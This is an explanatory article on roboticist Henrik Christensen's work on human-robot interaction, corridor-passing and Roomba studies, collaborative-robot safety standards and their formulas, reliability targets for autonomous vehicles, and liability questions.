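# Henrik Christensen on safe robots, human-robot interaction and safety standards

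## Christensen's role and his early work on robots near people, 2005 to 2010

Henrik I. Christensen is a roboticist at the University of California San Diego. For more than twenty years he has worked on human-robot interaction, which studies and designs the ways people and robots share space, communicate and work together. In the mid-2000s he was at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm and chaired the European Robotics Network. He was founding director of Georgia Tech's robotics institute from 2006 to 2016, according to his Hamlyn Symposium biography, and then moved to San Diego. His UC San Diego profile, *Henrik Christensen*, also lists him as co-founder of six companies, so he has both a commercial and an academic stake in the field.

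He is best known outside the laboratory for the US robotics roadmap, a report on the state and needs of American robotics. It first came out in 2009, with new editions in 2013, 2016, 2020 and 2024. Many people write it. For the 2024 edition, the Computing Community Consortium's *A Roadmap for US Robotics*, the organisers called for two-page white papers in June 2023. They received roughly 60 and drew on another 60 from a related process. They then held workshops in Pennsylvania, Texas and Arizona with people from universities and industry. The following spring, the organisers spent a weekend in San Diego writing the main sections with help from a synthesis team of twelve. Christensen signed the preface.

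The preface is clearly Christensen's own, but a sentence about safety in a later chapter may have started in someone else's white paper and changed at a workshop before it reached an editor. Although he presumably agrees with most of what he edits, such a sentence is better evidence of what the contributors could accept than of what he thinks. Interviews, talks and papers under his own name are a more reliable guide to his views.

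An industrial robot is a programmable machine, usually an arm, that works in manufacturing and traditionally stands behind a fence. A collaborative robot shares a workspace with people without a fence, although current standards apply the word "collaborative" to the application rather than the robot. Service robots do useful work outside manufacturing, in places like hospitals, hotels, shops and homes.

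A safety standard is a published set of requirements that experts have agreed on. It is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. Certification is a formal finding, usually by an independent body, that a product or system meets a standard. American factories have both law and standards. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 covers machinery in general, while an industry association that dates from 1974 has done much of the work on rules specific to robots, according to Schneier on Security's *On Robots Killing People* (2023). The act concerns workplaces, so it does little for families with robots at home.

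### The robot-ethics group of 2006

Early in 2006 a group of robot experts met in Genoa to discuss how to keep robots from harming people outside factories. They modelled their effort on the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists have campaigned against the spread of nuclear weapons since 1957, and announced their first findings in Palermo that March. Christensen was one of the organisers. In June, The Economist's *Trust Me, I'm A Robot* (2006) quoted him as saying that "security, safety and sex are the big concerns."

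The magazine illustrated those words with examples. Should people allow robots into their homes that are strong or heavy enough to crush someone? Is "system malfunction" a defence for a robotic fighter plane that fires on civilians? Should the law permit sex dolls that look like children? The journalist did not attribute these questions to Christensen, but did report his view that they would become more relevant within a few years and that it was crucial to start thinking about safety and ethical guidelines at once.

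The argument for acting quickly was based on sales. Households had more than 600,000 robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers by the end of 2003, and forecasters expected over 4 million by the end of 2007. South Korea wanted a robot in every home by 2020. The same Economist article reported 77 robot-related accidents in Britain in the previous year, but without a count of robots or hours worked, the figure is little help in judging how risky any one machine was. The growth was also in small cleaning and mowing machines, which are much less dangerous than a robot that could crush its owner.

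In *Ethical robots?* (2006), a philosopher on the blog The Philosophy of Information complained that the article contained no ethics "in the sense in which a philosopher would use this word", only safety, legal responsibility and sex. The blogger thought even the passage on dolls missed the interesting problem of whether synthetic pornography is immoral when it involves no real person except the user. But the blogger granted that the practical issues mattered and were probably one of the best ways to get people to take the moral questions seriously.

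This seems a fair description of the magazine piece, but it fits the group itself less well. Later that month, The Sunday Times' *No sex please, robot, just clean the floor* (2006) outlined the group's planned code of ethics, which was to cover human control of robots, illegal use, protection of the data robots collect, and ways to identify and trace each machine. Data protection and human control go beyond accidents and liability. Still, these are all rules for makers and users, and none covers, for example, whether it is good for an old person to have a machine for company.

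Christensen's call for early guidelines holds up against the philosopher's objection, because deciding how much risk of injury a family should bear from a household machine is already a moral question, and engineers can act on it. The objection is stronger against the claim that three words covered the main concerns.

The Sunday Times piece also included the worry that robots that learn from experience might become impossible to predict. Neither Christensen's slogan nor the blog covered this, and the newspaper did not attribute it to him. But by then he had spent some time on a much simpler version of the problem, with a robot that did not learn.

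### Passing a robot in a corridor

One simple problem in Christensen's early work was how a robot should act when it meets someone in a corridor who has no idea how it will behave. In *Embodied social interaction for robots*, Christensen and Pacchierotti argued that how a robot moves is essential to whether people perceive it as safe. Jerky motion, for instance, makes it look unstable. They also warned that the idea had to be tested on users before anyone could draw final conclusions.

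They started from proxemics, the anthropologist Edward Hall's account of the distances people keep from one another. In the version the Stockholm group used most, the intimate zone extends 45 cm from the body, the personal zone to 1.2 m and the social zone to 3.5 m, with public space beyond. These distances vary considerably between cultures.

Pacchierotti, Christensen and Jensfelt, in *Embodied social interaction for service robots in hallway environments*, turned this into rules for a wheeled robot called Minnie, which used a laser scanner 33 cm above the floor to find people's legs. When Minnie met a person, it moved clearly to its right and stayed there until the two had passed each other, because returning to the middle too early might unsettle the person.

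According to Hall's zones, the robot should start moving aside when it is about 3 m from the person. The team chose 6 m because detection had to be reliable, the robot could not manoeuvre quickly and people needed warning. In the tests, the person walked at about 1 m/s and the robot drove towards them at about 0.6 m/s, so they would close a 3 m gap in less than two seconds and a 6 m gap in nearly four.

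Minnie aims to be furthest to the side when it draws level with the person. By then it will have travelled D × v / (v − u), where D is the gap between them, v is the robot's speed and u is the person's speed, negative when the person is walking towards the robot. With a gap of 6 m and the speeds above, that gives 6 × 0.6 / 1.6, or 2.25 m. Minnie keeps updating this distance, so when a test person stopped halfway, the robot stayed on the right until it had passed them.

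The robot stopped when its rules didn't cover a situation. It stopped when a person cut across its path to enter an office, because passing on the left would have broken the convention people expect. It also stopped 2.5 m short of a paper bin near the middle of the corridor, because the bin might have been a person the tracker had missed, and a late swerve could have looked unpredictable to them. This cautious design assumed a corridor normally free of obstacles and dealt with one person at a time, and the robot would probably have stood still a lot in a busy hospital.

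In a pilot study reported in *Human-robot embodied interaction in hallway settings*, Pacchierotti, Christensen and Jensfelt (2005) asked people to judge the robot's speed, how early it moved aside and how much room it left. Participants preferred a speed of 0.6 m/s and a robot that began to move aside 6 m away. The sideways gap was the most critical of the three and the hardest to control, because the corridors were at most 2 m wide.

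In the main experiment of *Evaluation of Passing Distance for Social Robots*, Pacchierotti, Christensen and Jensfelt used a 2.5 m corridor and varied only the robot's passing distance, which was 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 m. Ten people from the university, five of them with a background in robotics or a related field, each walked past the robot six times and rated their comfort from 1 to 5. The 0.4 m distance scored best, with a mean of 4.25. Participants without a technical background gave it 4.4. The technical group slightly preferred 0.3 m, at 4.2 against 4.1, possibly because they walked faster and found the wider manoeuvre slow. One man felt the robot was paying him too much attention.

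The authors say that the results are not entirely statistically significant, and with five people in each group a difference of 0.1 means nothing. The design is also weak because the hypothesis was that people want a robot to stay out of their intimate zone, but all three gaps lay inside that zone, which the paper defines as ending at 45 cm. (Christensen and Pacchierotti had earlier put the boundary at 30 cm, which would place the widest gap outside it.) The scores suggest that people prefer a bit more room to a bit less, but they cannot show that 45 cm is a meaningful boundary for robots.

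The volunteers' comments and behaviour are more useful than the scores. Sometimes a volunteer had already left enough room, so the robot drove straight on. This was safe, but the volunteers disliked it. One complained that the robot "was not reacting to my presence". Pacchierotti and colleagues concluded that a robot should always signal that it has detected a person, even when it does not need to move aside. Two volunteers were scared on the first trial because they did not know what to expect. Comfort rose in the second round for all three gaps, which the team attributed partly to the robot's consistency in starting from the same place and turning to the right every time.

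A robot can avoid every collision and still fail the person walking towards it. Someone who misreads a robot may also step into its way. Three volunteers drifted to the left of the corridor, as if heading for an office, just where the robot was about to go, and it was the volunteers who corrected course.

In *Design of an office guide robot for social interaction studies*, Pacchierotti, Christensen and Jensfelt (2006) built the passing behaviour into a robot that guided people around an office, so that they could study encounters that weren't staged. The robot ran for almost seven hours and had 64 interactions, 13 of which involved passing someone. The trial showed that the method works outside a staged test, but it included too few passes to determine the right passing distance.

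### Living with a robot vacuum cleaner

At Georgia Tech, Christensen, JaYoung Sung and Rebecca Grinter studied what happens when people live with a robot for months. The robot was the Roomba, a low, round vacuum cleaner that iRobot has sold since 2002.

In *My Roomba Is Rambo* (2007), Sung, Guo and colleagues interviewed 30 owners, chosen from an online forum for their enthusiasm. Twenty-seven had changed their homes to suit the robot, usually by lifting cables off the floor or moving furniture. One woman threw out a shaggy rug, and another owner bought a refrigerator with room for the Roomba underneath. Owners rescued the robot when it got stuck, cleaned its brushes and forgave its faults. Some said tidying up for it was the least they could do.

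Owners this attached to their robot vacuums are not typical, and a larger survey found a lower figure. In *Housewives or Technophiles?*, Sung, Grinter and colleagues surveyed 379 owners online and found that 48% had modified their homes, 38 of them before first running the robot. Over 90% of the responses came through one San Francisco listings site, and the team acknowledged that it still needed to hear from people who had stopped using their Roombas.

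The third project dealt with some of this by giving robots to people who had never owned a robotic appliance. For *Robots in the Wild*, Sung, Christensen and Grinter (2009) followed 30 households in the Atlanta area for six months each. They visited each household a week before the robot came, on the day it arrived, and again after two weeks, two months and six months. One household left before the last visit, so they made 149 visits in all. People's habits with the robot took about two months to settle. After that, their use of it changed little, but they reported more technical problems.

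One participant liked her Roomba so much that she wrote to tell the researchers she had renamed it Ricky. When it broke down and they asked her to try fixing it herself, she accused them of handing out robots "preprogrammed to fail". Her household gave up on the robot after five months, although it had been satisfied with the cleaning.

Sung, Grinter and Christensen (2010), in *Domestic Robot Ecology*, compared what the families had expected with what they ended up doing. Before the robot came, every household marked the whole indoor area on a floor plan as where it would run. Six months later, people typically ran it in one room at a time and habitually folded rugs and put away wires first. In between, Roombas broke a full-length mirror, sucked up toys and damaged furniture. One family put a book under a lamp to stop the robot climbing its base, and somebody cut the tassels off a rug.

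Owners were forgiving in those first weeks because they thought the robot was still learning its surroundings, but it wasn't, and that model could not even map a house. This matters for safety because people who believe a machine is learning will expect it not to repeat an accident. Here, the owner prevented a repeat by moving the lamp.

The families were making their homes into more structured environments, where the layout and objects vary little and a robot rarely encounters anything unexpected. Factories do the same, but the employer pays for it and someone is responsible for maintaining it. At home, it depends on a person remembering to pick up the cables. One man had said at the start that he would rather not have a robot if he had to clear the floor for it, and he stopped after a few trials.

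These findings may not carry over to other households. The participants were mostly well educated, about half the households earned more than $100,000 a year, and they were all given Roombas to keep, which iRobot had donated. Sung and colleagues noticed that people tended to talk about the robot's good points, perhaps because they associated it with the visitors who had brought it, so the researchers used drawing exercises to bring out complaints. Any bias from these conditions probably made the robot look easier to live with than it was. The researchers expected later robots to map rooms and avoid obstacles, which would leave owners with less rearranging to do.

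The families also tested the Roomba's safety themselves. On the first day, parents put their feet under the moving Roomba to see whether it was accident-proof, and all 16 households with pets ran it in front of the animals and watched what happened. Such tests are reasonable with a small vacuum cleaner, but would not be with a robot heavy enough to crush somebody. The Economist had asked about robots that heavy in 2006, and Christensen returned to the subject in 2025, when companies began to offer humanoids for the home.

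## Factory robots without fences, 2009 to 2025

Factories have long used robots heavy enough to crush a person, and they protected people by keeping them out of the robots' reach. A conventional industrial robot repeats its programmed path even if a person is standing in it. In February 2009, the Computing Community Consortium (2009) estimated that less than 5% of industrial robots used sensors as part of their primary control system. Fences work for such robots, but they cost money and rule out jobs in which a person and a robot handle the same part.

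Contributors to the first US robotics roadmap, in 2009, named safe robot behaviour as one of five critical capabilities, according to Kellett (2009), in *Roadmap to the Future*. They also set targets for five, ten and fifteen years ahead. In its account of the roadmap, IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine (2012) listed lightweight, safe manipulation among the obstacles.

Christensen's own slides from the period have the same emphasis. *Building an National Robotics Program* (Christensen, 2011), a talk on how the roadmap became a national programme, sorts future robots into co-workers, co-inhabitants and co-protectors, and lists "Safe Manufacturing" among seven key capabilities. Christensen also wanted robots to "empower small and medium sized companies". Safety is harder to achieve in smaller companies because they tend to switch between production jobs often and are less likely to employ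 a safety engineer.

### The goals of 2013

The 2013 edition, organised by the Robotics Virtual Organization (2013), covered shared workspaces in more detail. Christensen, Ken Goldberg, Vijay Kumar and Elena Messina wrote the manufacturing chapter and took full responsibility for it. It is therefore closer to Christensen's own view than most roadmap text, although he was one of four authors. Their workshop also included people from ABB, FANUC, KUKA and Rethink Robotics, which all sold robots.

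The four authors objected to the phrase "intrinsically safe robot". In a chemical plant, intrinsically safe equipment cannot release enough energy to ignite a flammable gas. Applied to robots, the phrase had come to suggest a machine that could never hurt anyone, and they replied that "there is no foolproof system". They compared robots to cars, arguing that people pass each other on the highway at more than 70 mph because they understand what cars can do and have learned to accept the risk. Factory workers also accept some danger, and the authors proposed that robots should not add to it. They suggested counting lost work days and said that a factory is on the right path if the number doesn't rise when robots arrive.

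The car comparison is less reassuring than it was apparently meant to be, because cars kill many people and roads rely heavily on pavements, crossings and barriers to keep traffic away from pedestrians. Workers also have less choice than drivers, since their employer usually chooses the robot.

A factory can apply the lost-work-days test, but the test works better for an industry than for a single firm. The same chapter describes a hypothetical job shop with five employees and a helpful robot. A shop that size may lose no days to injury in most years, with or without the robot, so the owner would learn little from the count. A robot that takes over heavy lifting could also prevent so many back injuries that total lost days fall even if it occasionally crushes a hand.

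The chapter set three goals for robots working with people:

| Due | Goal | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Broad use of safety-rated soft-axis guarding that is easy to program | Technology available, spread hard to measure |
| 2023 | Systems that respond properly to expected and unexpected human behaviour without losing performance | Partly met |
| 2028 | Systems that recognise and adapt to people and other robots in unstructured places | Not yet due |

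Soft-axis guarding replaces metal stops with software limits on how far each joint may move. "Safety-rated" means that the electronics and software must meet a set level of reliability and put the robot in a safe state if they detect a fault. Assembly's *How 'Safe Motion' Works With Robots* described how these limits let a manufacturer shrink the area a robot can reach. Manufacturing AUTOMATION described limits that stop or restrict the robot when somebody comes too close. The large robot makers now sell this technology, so the first goal was mainly to get it adopted.

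The second goal was harder. Suppose one worker reaches into the cell for a finished part at the usual moment, and another reaches in too early. A scanner can detect both and slow the robot, which keeps both workers safe but also slows the robot for the one who did nothing unusual. Telling the two apart requires a model of what people are doing, and the 2024 roadmap still listed that as a research problem.

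### Keeping a distance and limiting force

Much of the practical progress came through safety standards. BGIA (2009), the institute of Germany's accident insurers, published early recommendations for workplaces with collaborative robots in the same year as the first US roadmap. ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, had a new edition in 2011. Robohub's *Safety concerns for collaborative robots* (2014) reported on an American industry workshop where Erik Nieves of Yaskawa Motoman called the safety methods then in use "BC", for "Before Collaboration". ISO/TS 15066 added detailed guidance on collaborative robots in 2016.

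These documents recognised four methods of collaboration. With a safety-rated monitored stop, the robot stands still while a person is in the shared space. With hand guiding, the person steers the arm directly. Speed and separation monitoring keeps the robot far enough away to stop before reaching anyone. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it gentle enough not to injure the person.

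For speed and separation monitoring, a simplified form of the required distance is:

S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + B + C

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. T_r is the time the system takes to react, T_s is the time the robot then takes to stop, and B is the distance it covers while braking. C is an allowance for how far a hand can reach in before the sensor detects it, and for errors in measuring position.

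For example, a person might be walking at 1.6 m/s toward a robot that moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s and then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.3 s. The person covers 0.64 m before the robot stops. The robot covers 0.10 m before it reacts and 0.15 m while braking. With an allowance of 0.20 m, the required separation is 1.09 m. If the robot moves at half the speed, the same brakes stop it in half the time, and the required separation falls to about 0.69 m.

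Most of the gap in the first case allows for the distance the person walks, so better brakes help mainly by giving the person less time to reach the robot. The robot needs this gap all around the area it moves in, so a cell without a fence can take up more floor than a cell with one. That matters to the small firms Christensen hoped to reach.

Power and force limiting starts from the energy of a collision. ISO/TS 15066 treats the body as a spring. If the spring absorbs all the energy of the relative motion, then ½μv² = F²/2k, and the highest permissible speed is:

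v = F / √(μk)

F is the force limit and k is the stiffness of the body part. μ combines the mass of the body part, m_H, and the mass of the robot, m_R, as 1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R. In the specification, m_R is half the mass of the robot's moving parts plus the whole load.

In an example of a brief blow to the chest, the force limit is 280 N, the stiffness is 25,000 N/m and the body mass is 40 kg. A small arm with 10 kg of moving parts and a 1 kg load has an effective mass of 6 kg. The reduced mass μ is then about 5.2 kg, and the arm may travel at about 0.78 m/s. A larger arm with 60 kg of moving parts and a 10 kg load has an effective mass of 40 kg, which raises μ to 20 kg and lowers the speed limit to about 0.40 m/s, so it takes about twice as long to travel the same distance.

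The calculation assumes that the person can move away with the blow. Even a light arm can seriously harm someone pinned against a wall or a table if it keeps pushing, so designers have to treat clamping as a separate case, with lower force limits.

The 2024 roadmap, published by the Computing Community Consortium, described the same conflict: a robot must be strong enough for a job such as moving a table, yet "soft" enough not to endanger anyone it touches. If the larger arm had a padded cover with the same stiffness as the chest, the combined stiffness would halve and the permissible speed would rise from 0.40 to 0.56 m/s. But the cover would not soften the corner of a table the arm was carrying. The roadmap called for research into joints and surfaces that can change their stiffness, so that a robot could be firm while lifting and yielding when it meets a person.

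### Whether the fence has gone

The 2020 roadmap, also from the Computing Community Consortium, used much more confident language. According to its executive summary, factories no longer needed physical barriers to keep robots and people apart, which made robots cheaper to deploy. Because 79 people attended the workshops, this statement is weak evidence of Christensen's own view.

Some factories fit the description. GlobalSpec's *I, Cobot* reports a Ford trial, begun in July 2016, in which collaborative robots developed with KUKA helped workers fit shock absorbers to Fiestas. As a general statement, though, the sentence is hard to reconcile with figures a few pages later in the same roadmap. Of the more than 422,000 industrial robots installed worldwide in 2018, fewer than 14,000 (3.24%) were collaborative. Sales of collaborative robots grew by 23%, only slightly faster than those of traditional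 robots. The contributors blamed lack of awareness and poor evaluation of the business case, among other things.

Physics probably accounts for some of it too. Sanneman, Fourie and Shah (2020) noted that lightweight or collaborative robots can be too slow, or carry too little, for some industrial uses. One reason, which follows from the force calculation, is that a robot cannot move a heavy part quickly and keep the energy of a collision low.

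Safety specialists object more fundamentally that an arm cannot be collaborative by itself, because its safety also depends on the tool it carries. An arm pressing with 50 N exerts 5 N/cm² through a padded surface of 10 cm², but 2,500 N/cm² through a blade edge 2 cm long and 0.1 mm wide. The arm, its software and its force limit are the same in both cases, but the second needs a guard. Robinson (2023) noted in *Be on guard for cobot safety* that not every "collaborative robot" is free of guards.

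In the GlobalSpec article, Jobin, an engineer at the gripper maker Robotiq, pointed out that a person can be crushed between the gripper and the table, so whoever installs the robot must assess the whole work cell. Jobin also wanted a new assessment whenever the cell changes to a different type of task. This makes the robot less attractive to a small firm that bought it because it could switch jobs every week.

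The 2020 sentence is true of only some applications. As written, it could lead a buyer to think that the choice of arm alone determines whether a fence is needed.

### The 2025 revision

In line with the experts' objection, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 drops "collaborative robot" as a category and uses the term "collaborative application" instead. It also incorporates the content of ISO/TS 15066, so companies no longer need a separate specification for shared workspaces. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers, and part 2 is for those who build robots into working cells.

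The new edition also sets out more explicitly how reliable each safety function has to be. It sorts robots into two classes, with lighter requirements for small machines that can do little harm. It covers cybersecurity where an intruder could affect safety, for example by changing a software speed limit over the network.

The United States adopted the two parts in ANSI/A3 R15.06 and provided for a third, aimed at companies that use robots. The third part makes sense given Jobin's warning, because the maker who tests an arm and the installer who assesses the cell are unlikely to be there two years later when a supervisor fits a different gripper or moves the table closer to the wall.

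None of this shows whether shared workspaces have been as safe as fenced ones. Applying the 2013 test would require data on lost work days per hour worked in comparable shared and fenced cells. An accident count alone, like the British figure from 2006, would not be enough.

### What the 2024 roadmap still asked for

The 2024 contributors wanted safety-rated, certifiable detection of people, so that software never commands a robot to move into space occupied by a person. An ordinary safety scanner detects anything that enters a zone and can stop the robot without distinguishing a leg from a pallet. A camera with a learned system can identify an arm or a head, which would let the robot work closer to people, but someone has to show how often the system misses one. The contributors listed the certification of learned controllers as a growing need.

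They also asked for better planners, the software that chooses a robot's movements. Many planners search for an efficient route using a model of the robot and a limited model of its surroundings. In a cell shared with people, the shortest path may bring the arm within the protective distance of a worker, and the safety system then stops it. A planner that predicted the worker's position could choose a longer path that lets the robot finish sooner.

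The third request was for legible motion, which lets a person see early what the robot is about to do. If two bins stand side by side and an arm heads straight between them, the worker can't tell which bin it will go to until the last moment. Swinging a little wide towards the correct bin takes longer but gives the worker time to move. Christensen and his co-authors had asked for something similar in 2013, when they wrote that robots and people both need to signal their intentions in ways the other can easily understand.

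The two editions differ on how much the person should have to learn. The 2013 edition expected the person to be like a driver, who knows what a car can do and where the risks lie. In 2024 the contributors hoped that teams of people and robots would "just work", without training the people. The earlier position seems safer for a factory, where an employer can train everyone who enters the cell. It also fits better with the corridor experiments in Stockholm, where people grew more comfortable with practice.

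## How reliable a robot must be, 2016 to 2026

People can learn what a robot will do only if it does the same thing nearly every time. When the third US robotics roadmap came out in 2016, Christensen used human drivers and industrial robots as benchmarks for reliability. Human drivers cover about 100 million miles between fatal accidents, and he said it was "far from trivial" to design an autonomous system that does as well, according to UC San Diego's *New U.S. Robotics Roadmap calls for regulation, research and education* (2016). He also wanted self-driving cars to become more like industrial robots, which can run for three years without human intervention.

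Xconomy's *New U.S. “Roadmap” Lays Out Routes to Accelerate Robotic Technologies* also attributes both figures to him. The executive summary of the 2020 roadmap, from the Computing Community Consortium, repeats the sentence about drivers almost word for word, so here, unusually, a roadmap's wording is very probably Christensen's own.

The two measures differ greatly in scale. At an average of 30 mph, a car running day and night would cover about 790,000 miles in three years and take 380 years to cover 100 million. They also count different kinds of failure. A factory arm that stops because a part has jammed needs someone to free it, but it hurts nobody. A car that ran for three years without help and then killed someone would have a fatal accident rate more than 100 times that of human drivers.

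### What 100 million miles demands as proof

The figure for human drivers is roughly right. American vehicles covered 3.2 trillion miles in 2022, according to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company. Federal records list about 39,200 fatal crashes that year, or one per 82 million miles. The death rate fell from 1.33 per 100 million miles in 2022 to an estimated 1.2 in 2024.

Christensen's figure of 100 million miles is a stricter target for a fleet than it looks. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had a crash after 100 miles. Christensen's figure is the first kind, but a taxi company counts only its own cars' miles, so it should compare itself with the second kind.

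The harder problem is proving that a fleet meets the target. If fatal crashes happen independently at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is:

P(0) = e^(−λn)

To rule out a rate of λ or worse with 95% confidence, this chance has to be 5% or less, which gives:

n = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

Under the statistical rule of three, a fleet must drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show a rate of no more than one in 100 million miles. A hundred test cars averaging 30 mph around the clock would need more than 11 years to drive that far. One fatal crash raises the requirement to about 474 million miles, and two raise it to about 630 million.

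A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 5% chance of getting through the first 300 million miles without a fatal crash, while one ten times safer would have a 74% chance. The test suits systems that are much better than people and is of little use for one that only matches them. It also assumes that the fatal crash rate stays constant, so a company that updates its software every few months has to argue that miles driven with the old version still count.

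### Errors in seeing and grasping

Few robots will drive 300 million miles, so engineers also need targets for single components. The 2024 roadmap, also from the Computing Community Consortium, gives some in its chapter on perception. Error rates on a standard image-classification test had fallen from more than 25% to below 5% in a decade, but the contributors thought robots needed much better. They called it unacceptable for a car to miss a person in front of it 1% of the time, for a home robot to mis-grasp objects 5% of the time, or for a medical robot to mistake the liver for the spleen 1% of the time. They also ruled out a car that reacts one second late, which at 30 mph would travel more than 13 m before responding.

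These figures describe failure, but the roadmap does not specify what level of reliability would be acceptable or what the percentages count. If a car meets 20 people crossing the road each day and misses 1% of them, it misses one person every five days on average. If it misses a person in 1% of camera images, the next image, a fraction of a second later, may correct the mistake. That helps only if the errors are independent, and a person in dark clothing against a dark wall may be missed in every image.

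The grasping figure shows how small errors add up over a chore. If clearing a table takes 20 grasps and each fails 5% of the time, the chance of finishing without a mistake is:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

To clear the table without a mistake 99% of the time, the robot would have to fail only about once in 2,000 grasps.

This calculation is too pessimistic if the robot can recover from its errors. Suppose it notices every failed grasp and tries once more, with the same 5% chance of failing. It then fails on only 0.25% of objects and clears the table 95% of the time. Many errors are also harmless, such as dropping a sock that can go back in the basket. If one failed grasp in ten breaks something, the robot gets through about 90% of its chores without damage. A family that runs it every day would still have something broken about every ten days.

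Errors also tend to cluster. If the robot failed at everything on bad days and nothing on good ones, it would finish 95% of its chores perfectly with the same 5% average failure rate. But if its camera cannot detect clear glass, trying again does not help, and a family with many clear glasses would have far more breakages than you would expect from the average. A developer therefore has to know which objects cause failures as well as how often failures happen.

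A robot that drops things is unreliable, but it is dangerous only if what it drops is hot, sharp or heavy, or if somebody is underneath. A robot that stops whenever it is unsure can be safe but almost useless, like the corridor robot in Stockholm that waited for paper bins.

### Why learned systems are hard to certify

Certification traditionally suits machines whose designers can list what might go wrong. An engineer assessing a safety scanner can check that faults such as a broken wire or a dirty window stop the robot. A learned system, whose behaviour comes from training data, can fail even when every part is working, for example when it meets something unlike its training examples.

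The 2024 contributors wrote that it can be difficult or impossible to know what such a system will do in every situation, or why it acted as it did. They explained that most vision systems treat the training data as if it covered everything the system will ever see. Simulation helps only in part, since most practitioners still find large surprises in real-world trials. An attacker can also alter what a camera sees to cause a wrong prediction.

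Good components do not guarantee a good robot. A new detector might miss fewer people but take longer to process each image, so the car brakes later. Or it might detect people who aren't there, making the car brake so often that other drivers run into the back of it. Somebody has to test the complete system, which the contributors acknowledged is slow and laborious. Training one network to go directly from images to actions avoids joining up separate parts, but the result transfers poorly to similar tasks.

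One remedy they proposed is active testing, which searches for the situations most likely to reveal a failure. A tester could start with a simulated pedestrian whom the car barely avoids, then vary the light, the walking speed and the position of a parked van until the car hits the pedestrian. This finds problems much faster than random driving. Because the tester chooses difficult cases, the results do not directly give the failure rate on real roads. Finding no failure also does not prove that none exists.

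Engineers can also use logs from earlier runs to test a change before trying it on people. Suppose a robot passes people on the wide side of a corridor 90% of the time and on the narrow side 10%. It comes too close in 1% of the wide passes and 5% of the narrow ones, or 1.4% overall. If a new controller would choose each side half the time, the estimated overall rate is 3%. Statisticians get this estimate by giving more weight to the old narrow passes. The method fails if the old robot never used the narrow side, or used it only when people were standing still.

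Engineers use formal verification to prove mathematically that a system has some property in every state their model allows, for example that an arm never enters a marked area. The proof covers only the model, though, and "never hit a pedestrian" is much harder to specify than a boundary on a factory floor. The contributors asked for methods that could handle complete systems in places that are hard to model.

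Another approach leaves the learned controller alone and limits what it can do. The roadmap mentions control barrier functions, which define a safe region and stop the robot from approaching its edge too fast. Take a robot heading straight towards a person who is standing still. With d as the distance between them and d_min as the smallest distance allowed, a simple limit on its speed v is:

v ≤ α (d − d_min)

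If α is 1 per second and d_min is 0.5 m, the robot may move at 1.5 m/s when it is 2 m away and 0.5 m/s when it is 1 m away, and it must stop at 0.5 m. The learned controller can propose any speed, and the safety controller reduces speeds above the limit to the limit. A real robot also needs room to brake, which the separation formula for factory robots includes. The contributors noted that the method is still hard to apply to robots with many joints and to groups of robots, and that the calculations must be fast enough to run on board.

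The limit also depends on knowing d. If the camera misses the person, the safety controller will let the robot drive into them at full speed. The contributors therefore wanted vision components to report the uncertainty in their results, so that the robot can slow down or move to get a better view. These reports are useful only if they are accurate, so a detector that gives 99% confidence should be right about 99 times in 100. They are most likely to be inaccurate for unfamiliar objects, which is also when the robot most needs the warning.

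The safety controller seems the most useful of these remedies in the near term, because engineers can analyse it without understanding the whole learned system. But it works best with an independent sensor, such as a laser scanner, that does not share the camera's blind spots. This approach fits the roadmap's separate call for fail-safes that prevent harm.

### Who decides what is safe enough

No test can settle how much risk people should accept. The 2020 roadmap's short chapter on law and ethics gives government a key role in deciding "how safe is safe enough?" Aviation regulators would set thresholds for delivery drones, road-safety regulators would set them for autonomous vehicles, and someone would then have to test whether products met them. The professions would have a say in work that needs specialist training. For example, doctors would have to approve a robot that performs surgery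 on its own.

The chapter does not claim to represent a consensus, and it gives no threshold of its own. Even "as safe as a human driver" could mean different standards, because the average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, and a regulator could reasonably expect a robot to match a sober, attentive one.

The contributors also wanted independent researchers to check whether robots behave as intended. They worried that American laws against unauthorised computer access and breaking digital locks might make this work illegal, and asked lawmakers to clarify that people may reverse-engineer a robot's software to assess its safety. The request is modest and would clearly help buyers, who otherwise have to rely largely on the manufacturer's tests.

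On liability, the chapter describes a home robot that injures somebody while running an app from another company. The victim will probably seek compensation from the manufacturer, which has more money. But making the manufacturer pay for injuries caused by any app could discourage it from letting other companies write software for its robots. The contributors left courts and lawmakers to find rules that compensate victims without removing the incentive to innovate.

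Their second example is a car with a learned system that experiments with ways to save fuel. It runs its engine in a closed garage to charge the battery, causing serious harm that nobody intended or expected. Courts usually award compensation for harm that was intended or foreseeable, so the victim might get nothing. That would be a poor result, because a company that lets a car experiment with its engine can foresee that some experiments will be dangerous, even if it can't predict which, and is better placed than the victim to prevent them. The chapter also suggested reconsidering no-fault insurance, which pays victims without first deciding who was to blame.

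By 2024 the contributors wanted safety standards to cover machine learning and to be consistent across countries. The established standards dealt with industrial robots, and the contributors saw a significant need for up-to-date standards for more general uses. With consistent standards, a manufacturer would not have to certify the same robot several times. But a shared standard could also spread a weak test to many countries, so it makes most sense once regulators have evidence that the test predicts accidents. Christensen had already pressed in 2016 for the many technologies in self-driving cars to converge on a single standard.

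### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are the best available test of Christensen's 100-million-mile yardstick. In an interview with the index company VettaFi, apparently from late 2025 and published by ETF Trends, he said the field was "finally getting over the hump". Waymo had just announced launches in six more cities. He was answering a question about company valuations, and he advises the ROBO Global stock indexes, which include robotics companies. He meant that the technology was reaching the market, which is a weaker claim than saying it meets his yardstick.

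Waymo's newest figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. Regardless of who was at fault, its cars had 0.01 crashes per million miles that seriously injured or killed someone, 95% fewer than the 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. The totals imply about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Waymo's cars also had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The reduction in serious or fatal crashes has held up as the fleet has grown. Waymo reported a 92% reduction at about 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported 94% at 220 million.

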